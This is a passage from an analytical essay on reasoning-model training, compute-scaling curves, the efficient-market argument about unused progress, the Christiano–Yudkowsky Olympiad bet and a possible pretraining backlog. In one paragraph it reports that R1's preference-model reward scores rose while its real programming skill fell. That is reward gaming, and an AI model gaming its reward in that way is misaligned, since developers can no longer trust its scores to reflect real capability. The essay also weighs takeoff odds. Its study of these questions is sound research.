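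The forecast was probably right that tenfold jumps every few months could not last, but it gave too much weight to compute as the source of progress.

### Problems, checkers and stable methods

DeepSeek and OpenAI began with problems that already had answers, such as questions from old mathematics contests and programming exercises with tests. Labs had to create more of these problems to improve their models further. *Kimi k1.5* describes selecting suitable problems, building checkers, generating test cases for programs and ordering the training by difficulty.

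Compared with V3, R1 gained 40.6 points on AIME but only 7.2 on SWE-bench Verified and 3.7 on Aider. DeepSeek attributed the weaker engineering results to the very limited amount of training data for such tasks. Training a model on software engineering requires environments, which are working copies of a program or computer system in which the model can act and a checker can judge the result. Good environments are expensive to build. If each attempt at a task costs $1 and training uses 300 attempts, a flawed task wastes $300 of compute, so it is reasonable to pay a programmer a similar amount to make a good one.

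Some work is slow and expensive to check. In an early 2025 article, Epoch AI gave the example of video editing, where people have to judge each decision. A lab can train a second model to judge the work instead, but DeepSeek found that this works only for a while. When it rewarded R1 for scoring well with a model of human preferences, the scores kept rising while R1's performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of training.

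The training method also had to remain stable over much longer runs. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to find out which choices matter, about four times as many as R1-Zero's training and on newer chips. They described each training run with a curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C chip-hours of training, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the compute at which R has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply R rises.

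For example, suppose two methods start at 30 per cent and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50 per cent and takes 1,000 chip-hours to get halfway from 30 per cent to its ceiling. The second has a ceiling of 60 per cent and takes 4,000 chip-hours to get halfway. After 1,000 chip-hours the first method leads by 40 per cent to 36. The two are equal at 5,000, and by 16,000 the second leads by 54 to 49. A lab that compared them only at 1,000 chip-hours would have picked the method that does worse in long runs.

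Khatri and colleagues found cases of this. Larger batches of problems and longer answers slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling. Some choices that worked in short runs made training unstable after about 4,000 chip-hours. Computing the model's last layer at higher precision, the fix MiniMax had found, raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent.

The final recipe, ScaleRL, combines only existing methods. It keeps the chips busy by letting the model keep generating text while its parameters are updated. It skips problems on which every attempt gets the same reward, and permanently drops any problem the model solves at least 90 per cent of the time. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours accurately predicted the results at 100,000. Labs had long been able to make such forecasts for pretraining.

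The individual ceilings are less certain than the general lesson. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, most versions reached a similar final level, and even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. The main experiments trained models on one set of about 53,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 held back from that set. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so the quality of the base model still mattered a great deal.

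### Quick capture and new investment

R1 is the clearest example of a lab using the gains quickly. DeepSeek spent under $300,000 on chip time, about 5 per cent of what V3's pretraining cost, and gained 6.6 points on the ECI, or about 13 months of progress at the old rate. Part of that gain came from longer answers, which users paid for. Several companies got a similar improvement within half a year of o1-preview.

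By June 2026 the trend for reasoning models was about 18 points above where the old trend would have been. The quick gain accounts for a little over a third of that lead if measured by R1's 6.6 points, or about a quarter if measured by the fitted jump of 4.7 points. The rest came after labs had started to spend heavily on compute, training environments and better methods. Not all of it came from reinforcement learning, since base models also improved.

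R1's gains over V3 varied a lot between tasks. On AIME 2024, R1 gained two-thirds of the points that V3 had missed. On SWE-bench Verified it gained an eighth, and most of the improvement required training tasks that nobody had yet built.

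## What the case implies for the efficient-market argument

The case of reasoning models fits the weak version of the efficient-market argument best and the strong version worst, with the conditional version in between. If the strong version is right, nobody in 2023 should have been able to identify a large gain that no lab had taken. The weak version allows for such a gain but implies that taking it would not give one developer a lead its rivals couldn't close. The conditional version implies that labs should have taken the gain quickly, because by 2023 language models were a crowded field where success was valuable and fairly easy to measure.

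### Slack that people could see

The history of inference compute is the strongest evidence here against the strong version of the argument. Researchers had published majority voting by the spring of 2022, and by July 2023 they had published estimates of how much extra inference compute could improve performance, but no lab sold a product built around long reasoning until September 2024. The press began reporting on OpenAI's new method in November 2023, yet none of its rivals released a reasoning model before it did.

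A defender will answer that the strong version covers only easy improvements, and that this one was not easy. Much of the gain required longer answers, which users had to pay for. The training took engineering that the early papers did not describe, and base models may have been too weak to benefit until about 2024.

Newer data weaken the excuse about base models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text, so a lower loss means better predictions (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss describes only the base model,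 so it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from work after pretraining. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

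If a base model no better than GPT-4o's at predicting text could support o3, then OpenAI probably had a good enough base model by May 2024, when GPT-4o came out. If GPT-4's was equally good, OpenAI had one by early 2023. The earlier date is less certain because GPT-4 divided text into tokens differently from GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected comparison could hide a real improvement. OpenAI also measured loss on a small sample of its own code, and low loss does not guarantee that a model will respond well to reasoning training. Ordinary test scores did not predict how well Wang and colleagues' Llama models would respond.

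The strong version of the efficient-market argument is false as a general rule, because visible slack lasted for at least months, and some of it for years. But the case does not supply the most damaging counterexample, which would be a large gain that experts knew about and left unused for years. A modest reasoning model, along with voting and other ways of using more compute to get better answers, probably lay unused for one to two years. The large gain more likely lay unused for three to twelve months. To support the claim that OpenAI could have built o1 in 2022, a critic would still need an experiment on an old base model, which nobody seems to have run.

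### Why no lab got out of reach

The size of the lead a company gets from using slack depends on how long its rivals take to follow, not on how long the slack went unused. A gain could go unused for ten years and still give nobody a lead if several companies take it in the same quarter. This is particularly likely when the slack builds up in published papers, because rivals already have the papers and need only learn that the method works.

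Epoch AI's central estimate of the jump is a tenfold compute-equivalent gain, the size that Yudkowsky thought could drive a jumpy history. While discussing the concentration of power with Yudkowsky in 2021, Christiano guessed that a year of software progress is worth about as much as doubling the hardware. At that rate, a tenfold gain is worth more than three years of software progress. Trends in the ECI give a smaller figure, around a year. On any of these measures, a company that had kept the gain to itself for long enough would have had a serious advantage.

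OpenAI could not keep the lead it gained from reasoning models. The ECI record rose by 6.6 points on the day o1-preview and o1-mini came out. That was 13 months of progress at the old rate but less than six months at the rate reasoning models later set, so the lead was worth less time as soon as others adopted the method. Google passed o1's score at the end of March 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI took the record back 16 days later with o3, and when Google's Gemini 3 Pro set a new record that November, OpenAI beat it in 23 days.

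A critic can object that the real lead began earlier. OpenAI had convincing results in October or November 2023, about a year before DeepSeek's first reasoning model and 16 or 17 months before Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is long enough to matter, if a company can use a new ability to speed up its own research. Suppose the ability makes research s times as fast, and rivals need T months to copy it. The leader then gains another

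(s − 1) × T months

of progress on them, on top of the original jump. With T at 13 months and s at 1.1, the extra lead is about five and a half weeks. With s at 2, it is 13 months.

In 2024 s was probably close to 1. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger notes that nobody credited coding agents with that year's speed-up, because the agents were not yet good enough. OpenAI spent most of its private lead turning a result into a product. By the autumn of 2026, according to METR, AI systems were speeding up Anthropic's research, so a year's secret lead would be worth far more to a lab like Anthropic then.

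The weak version of the argument is right about reasoning models by a wide margin, but the conditions favoured it. Several companies had base models strong enough for them to catch up, the method had been published, and the first large gains cost less than $300,000 in chip time. A gain that depended on a secret insight, or on a training run that only one company could afford, would be a much harder test.

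### Before and after a demonstration

The conditional version of the argument depends on whether the field was crowded. Christiano set a standard for this in 2021, when Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view required the research behind world-changing AI to be in the mainstream, and not in some odd corner that had more profitable alternatives a few months earlier. They agreed that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". Christiano accepted that a method could emerge suddenly, but he expected that by the time one did, the mere possibility would have attracted far more speculative investment than language models were getting in 2021.

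Reasoning training before late 2023 looks more like the odd corner. The published experiments mostly used models far smaller than the best available, and OpenAI was putting the vast majority of its resources into scaling up what it already had. A defender can fairly reply that Christiano was describing the approach to transformative AI, and that o1 was a better chatbot. If so, his view of that period can still hold, but the conditional version of the argument is less useful for forecasting anything earlier.

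Yudkowsky used an analogy to explain how a sensible investor could miss such a method. A company that breeds cheetahs for speed, and is free to copy whatever works in other species, would study falcons but not humans, because general intelligence doesn't make an animal faster until it has enough to build a car. Christiano thought the analogy failed because humans are very good at breeding animals, so a breeder could use intelligence to get faster cheetahs long before anybody built a car.

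Events at OpenAI partly support Yudkowsky. Until late 2023 its specialised mathematics systems scored higher than the general method, so anyone who compared current results would have kept improving the specialised ones. Christiano's objection also has some support, because rewarded reasoning had been mildly useful since *STaR* in 2022, though not useful enough to attract much money.

The condition that success be easy to measure was also only half met. A lab could measure a model's score on AIME in an afternoon, but a decision to invest depends on what a method would achieve after a much longer run on a better model, which the lab could not measure.

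The conditional version of the argument held up very well after OpenAI published its two charts. Five rivals released reasoning models within about six months. The announcement worked like a public price in a stock market, because it showed everyone at once how much reasoning training was worth. Before it, the same companies had the same papers and much of the same talent, but moved slowly or not at all. Competition therefore used up a demonstrated gain in months, but took a year or more to use up an undemonstrated one. This claim is narrower than Christiano's, and it leaves room for surprises wherever the only way to find out whether something works is to spend a lot of money on it.

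### The Olympiad bet

A prediction made beforehand deserves extra attention, because anyone can fit a theory to events afterwards. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the odds that Christiano and Yudkowsky gave to an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contestants' time limits. Christiano said 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years, and perhaps 20 per cent to a bronze or silver.

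He said in advance that a gold would suggest that "sociological facts and engineering effort" limit progress more than slow, smooth scaling does, and that it might raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff (a fast one) from 30 per cent to 50 per cent. This is close to the question of slack, because if abilities depend on somebody deciding to build them properly, they can lag behind what is possible and then arrive suddenly.

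In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems from that year's IMO. They scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold, so Yudkowsky won the bet. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming", according to a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano does not seem to have said publicly whether he then moved to 50 per cent.

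The result should not change anyone's view much. Yudkowsky gave it twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by at most two to one. If no AI had won gold, the ratio in Christiano's favour would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano said the win was worth one bit of credit, but agreed with a commenter that doubling Yudkowsky's weight because of it would be unreasonable, given how little thought either forecaster had put into the question.

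His planned change of mind, from 30 to 50 per cent, is also modest in terms of odds, which go from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 2.3. Given his overall estimate of 8 per cent for a gold, that implies he thought a gold was unlikely either way, at about 13 per cent if takeoff would be hard and about 6 per cent if it would not.

Others were less surprised. One commenter in 2022 gave a 30 per cent chance, and another expected most people working in deep learning to go above 16. A trader reported pushing the market down from 58 per cent to 40 and calling the bet a steal. Forecasts had been moving earlier for years. In July 2021, one public series put the median date of the first AI gold at 2043. A year later the median was 2029, and by July 2024 it was 2026. But Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad team, had predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30 per cent on the much easier MATH test by July 2025,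 and had thought most people too optimistic.

Christiano also warned before the event that a gold would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because theorem proving had drawn little investment. He added that there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. The first limit partly ceased to apply by 2025, because the medals went to language models, then the most crowded field in AI, and OpenAI described its model as a general one that it had not built for the contest. A critic can therefore conclude more from the result than Christiano allowed. But the bet tested only how soon a gold would come, and a fast, smooth trend would have won it just as a leap would. Google's AlphaProof had already reached silver in 2024 by solving four of the six problems, so a gold in 2025 is roughly what gradual progress would produce.

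The choice of problems helped as well. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team:

| Problem | Field | Difficulty rating | Google's and OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
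| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but this one had a single very hard problem. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems that Chen rated 25 or below. In May, Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. Epoch AI therefore saw the medals mainly as a gain in reliability, since the models got five proofs right with a single submission each. Extra inference compute had already brought the public Gemini 2.5 Pro partway to this result. By choosing among 32 of its own attempts at a time, it solved Problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on two others.

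Christiano also anticipated this. He wrote in the comments in 2022 that, with four tries, one year's paper would probably be fairly easy, and that this accounted for most of the chance of a gold. He was more confident about the hardest problems, and neither model solved Problem 6.

The medal came from reasoning models, so it is not separate evidence from them. If OpenAI and its rivals had adopted the method a year later, gold would probably have come after the deadline and Christiano would have won the bet, even though progress would have been no smoother. Someone who has already changed their mind because of o1 should not change it again by the same amount because of the Olympiad.

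### A backlog in pretraining?

OpenAI's loss record may contain a second case of slack, one that is more awkward for the conditional version of the argument. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to the figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Because loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the right next token, the typical probability rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 17 per cent a year after it.

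One explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog of unused improvements. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the timing fits what people already knew about OpenAI, which had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model that appeared around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied the improvements its researchers had collected in the meantime, and then used chips that had become available over the same period. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat but does not claim to be certain of it.

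A backlog of that kind could be large. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public recipes and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44 times. At that rate, about 1.9 times a year, two years of improvements would make training about 3.5 times as efficient. If the compute that a lab could put into one run was also growing fourfold a year, a lab that stood still for two years could then train with 16 times the compute, equivalent to about 57 times as much with the old methods. These numbers are only an illustration, because Patel and Han worked at a tiny scale and OpenAI has not said how much compute its runs used.

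The other explanation is that AI systems had begun to do the research. METR's findings at Anthropic are some evidence for this, and agents were becoming much more capable in the same months. But Pachocki's timetable fits this explanation less well. According to Lorica, he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027, a year after the break. AI systems may still have helped with code and experiments before then.

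nostalgebraist doubts the AI explanation even for Anthropic. In the ECI scores, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI research caused the second break, it is odd that each company sped up just once and by a similar amount. Perhaps both breaks came from large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic took up later. The scores are sparse, and METR had inside evidence that outsiders lack, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, one of the richest labs needed about a year longer than OpenAI to get the full benefit of a method whose first gains DeepSeek had copied in ten weeks.

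Some of the break may not be real, because the sample of code was small. Don't Worry About the Vase also reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact in the curve's shape, though the newsletter calls that unlikely.

A backlog seems the better explanation for the break at OpenAI, with AI research perhaps adding to it. That would count against the conditional version of the argument, because no part of the field was more crowded than pretraining, and loss is about as easy to measure as anything in AI. A defender can reply that OpenAI's failure was not the whole industry's, and that the argument holds as long as some rival kept improving its base models in those years.

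Reasoning training may have helped to create the backlog. Chips and good researchers are scarce, so when a new method returns more per dollar, a lab that invests sensibly will neglect the old one for a while. Raschka recalls that pretraining never stopped improving but had become boring, while reinforcement learning got most of the attention. Effort can also shift the other way. Pachocki has proposed that labs agree on common limits based partly on loss, and Lorica reports Anthropic's worry that a limit on pretraining would push labs to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. If effort moves like this, even an industry that invests well will usually have slack in whichever method it has stopped working on.

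The next year or so of data should help distinguish between the explanations. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should go back to falling slowly once the backlog is gone. If AI systems are now doing much of the research, the fast decline should continue or get steeper. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show sooner how much of the break came from better methods and how much from bigger runs.
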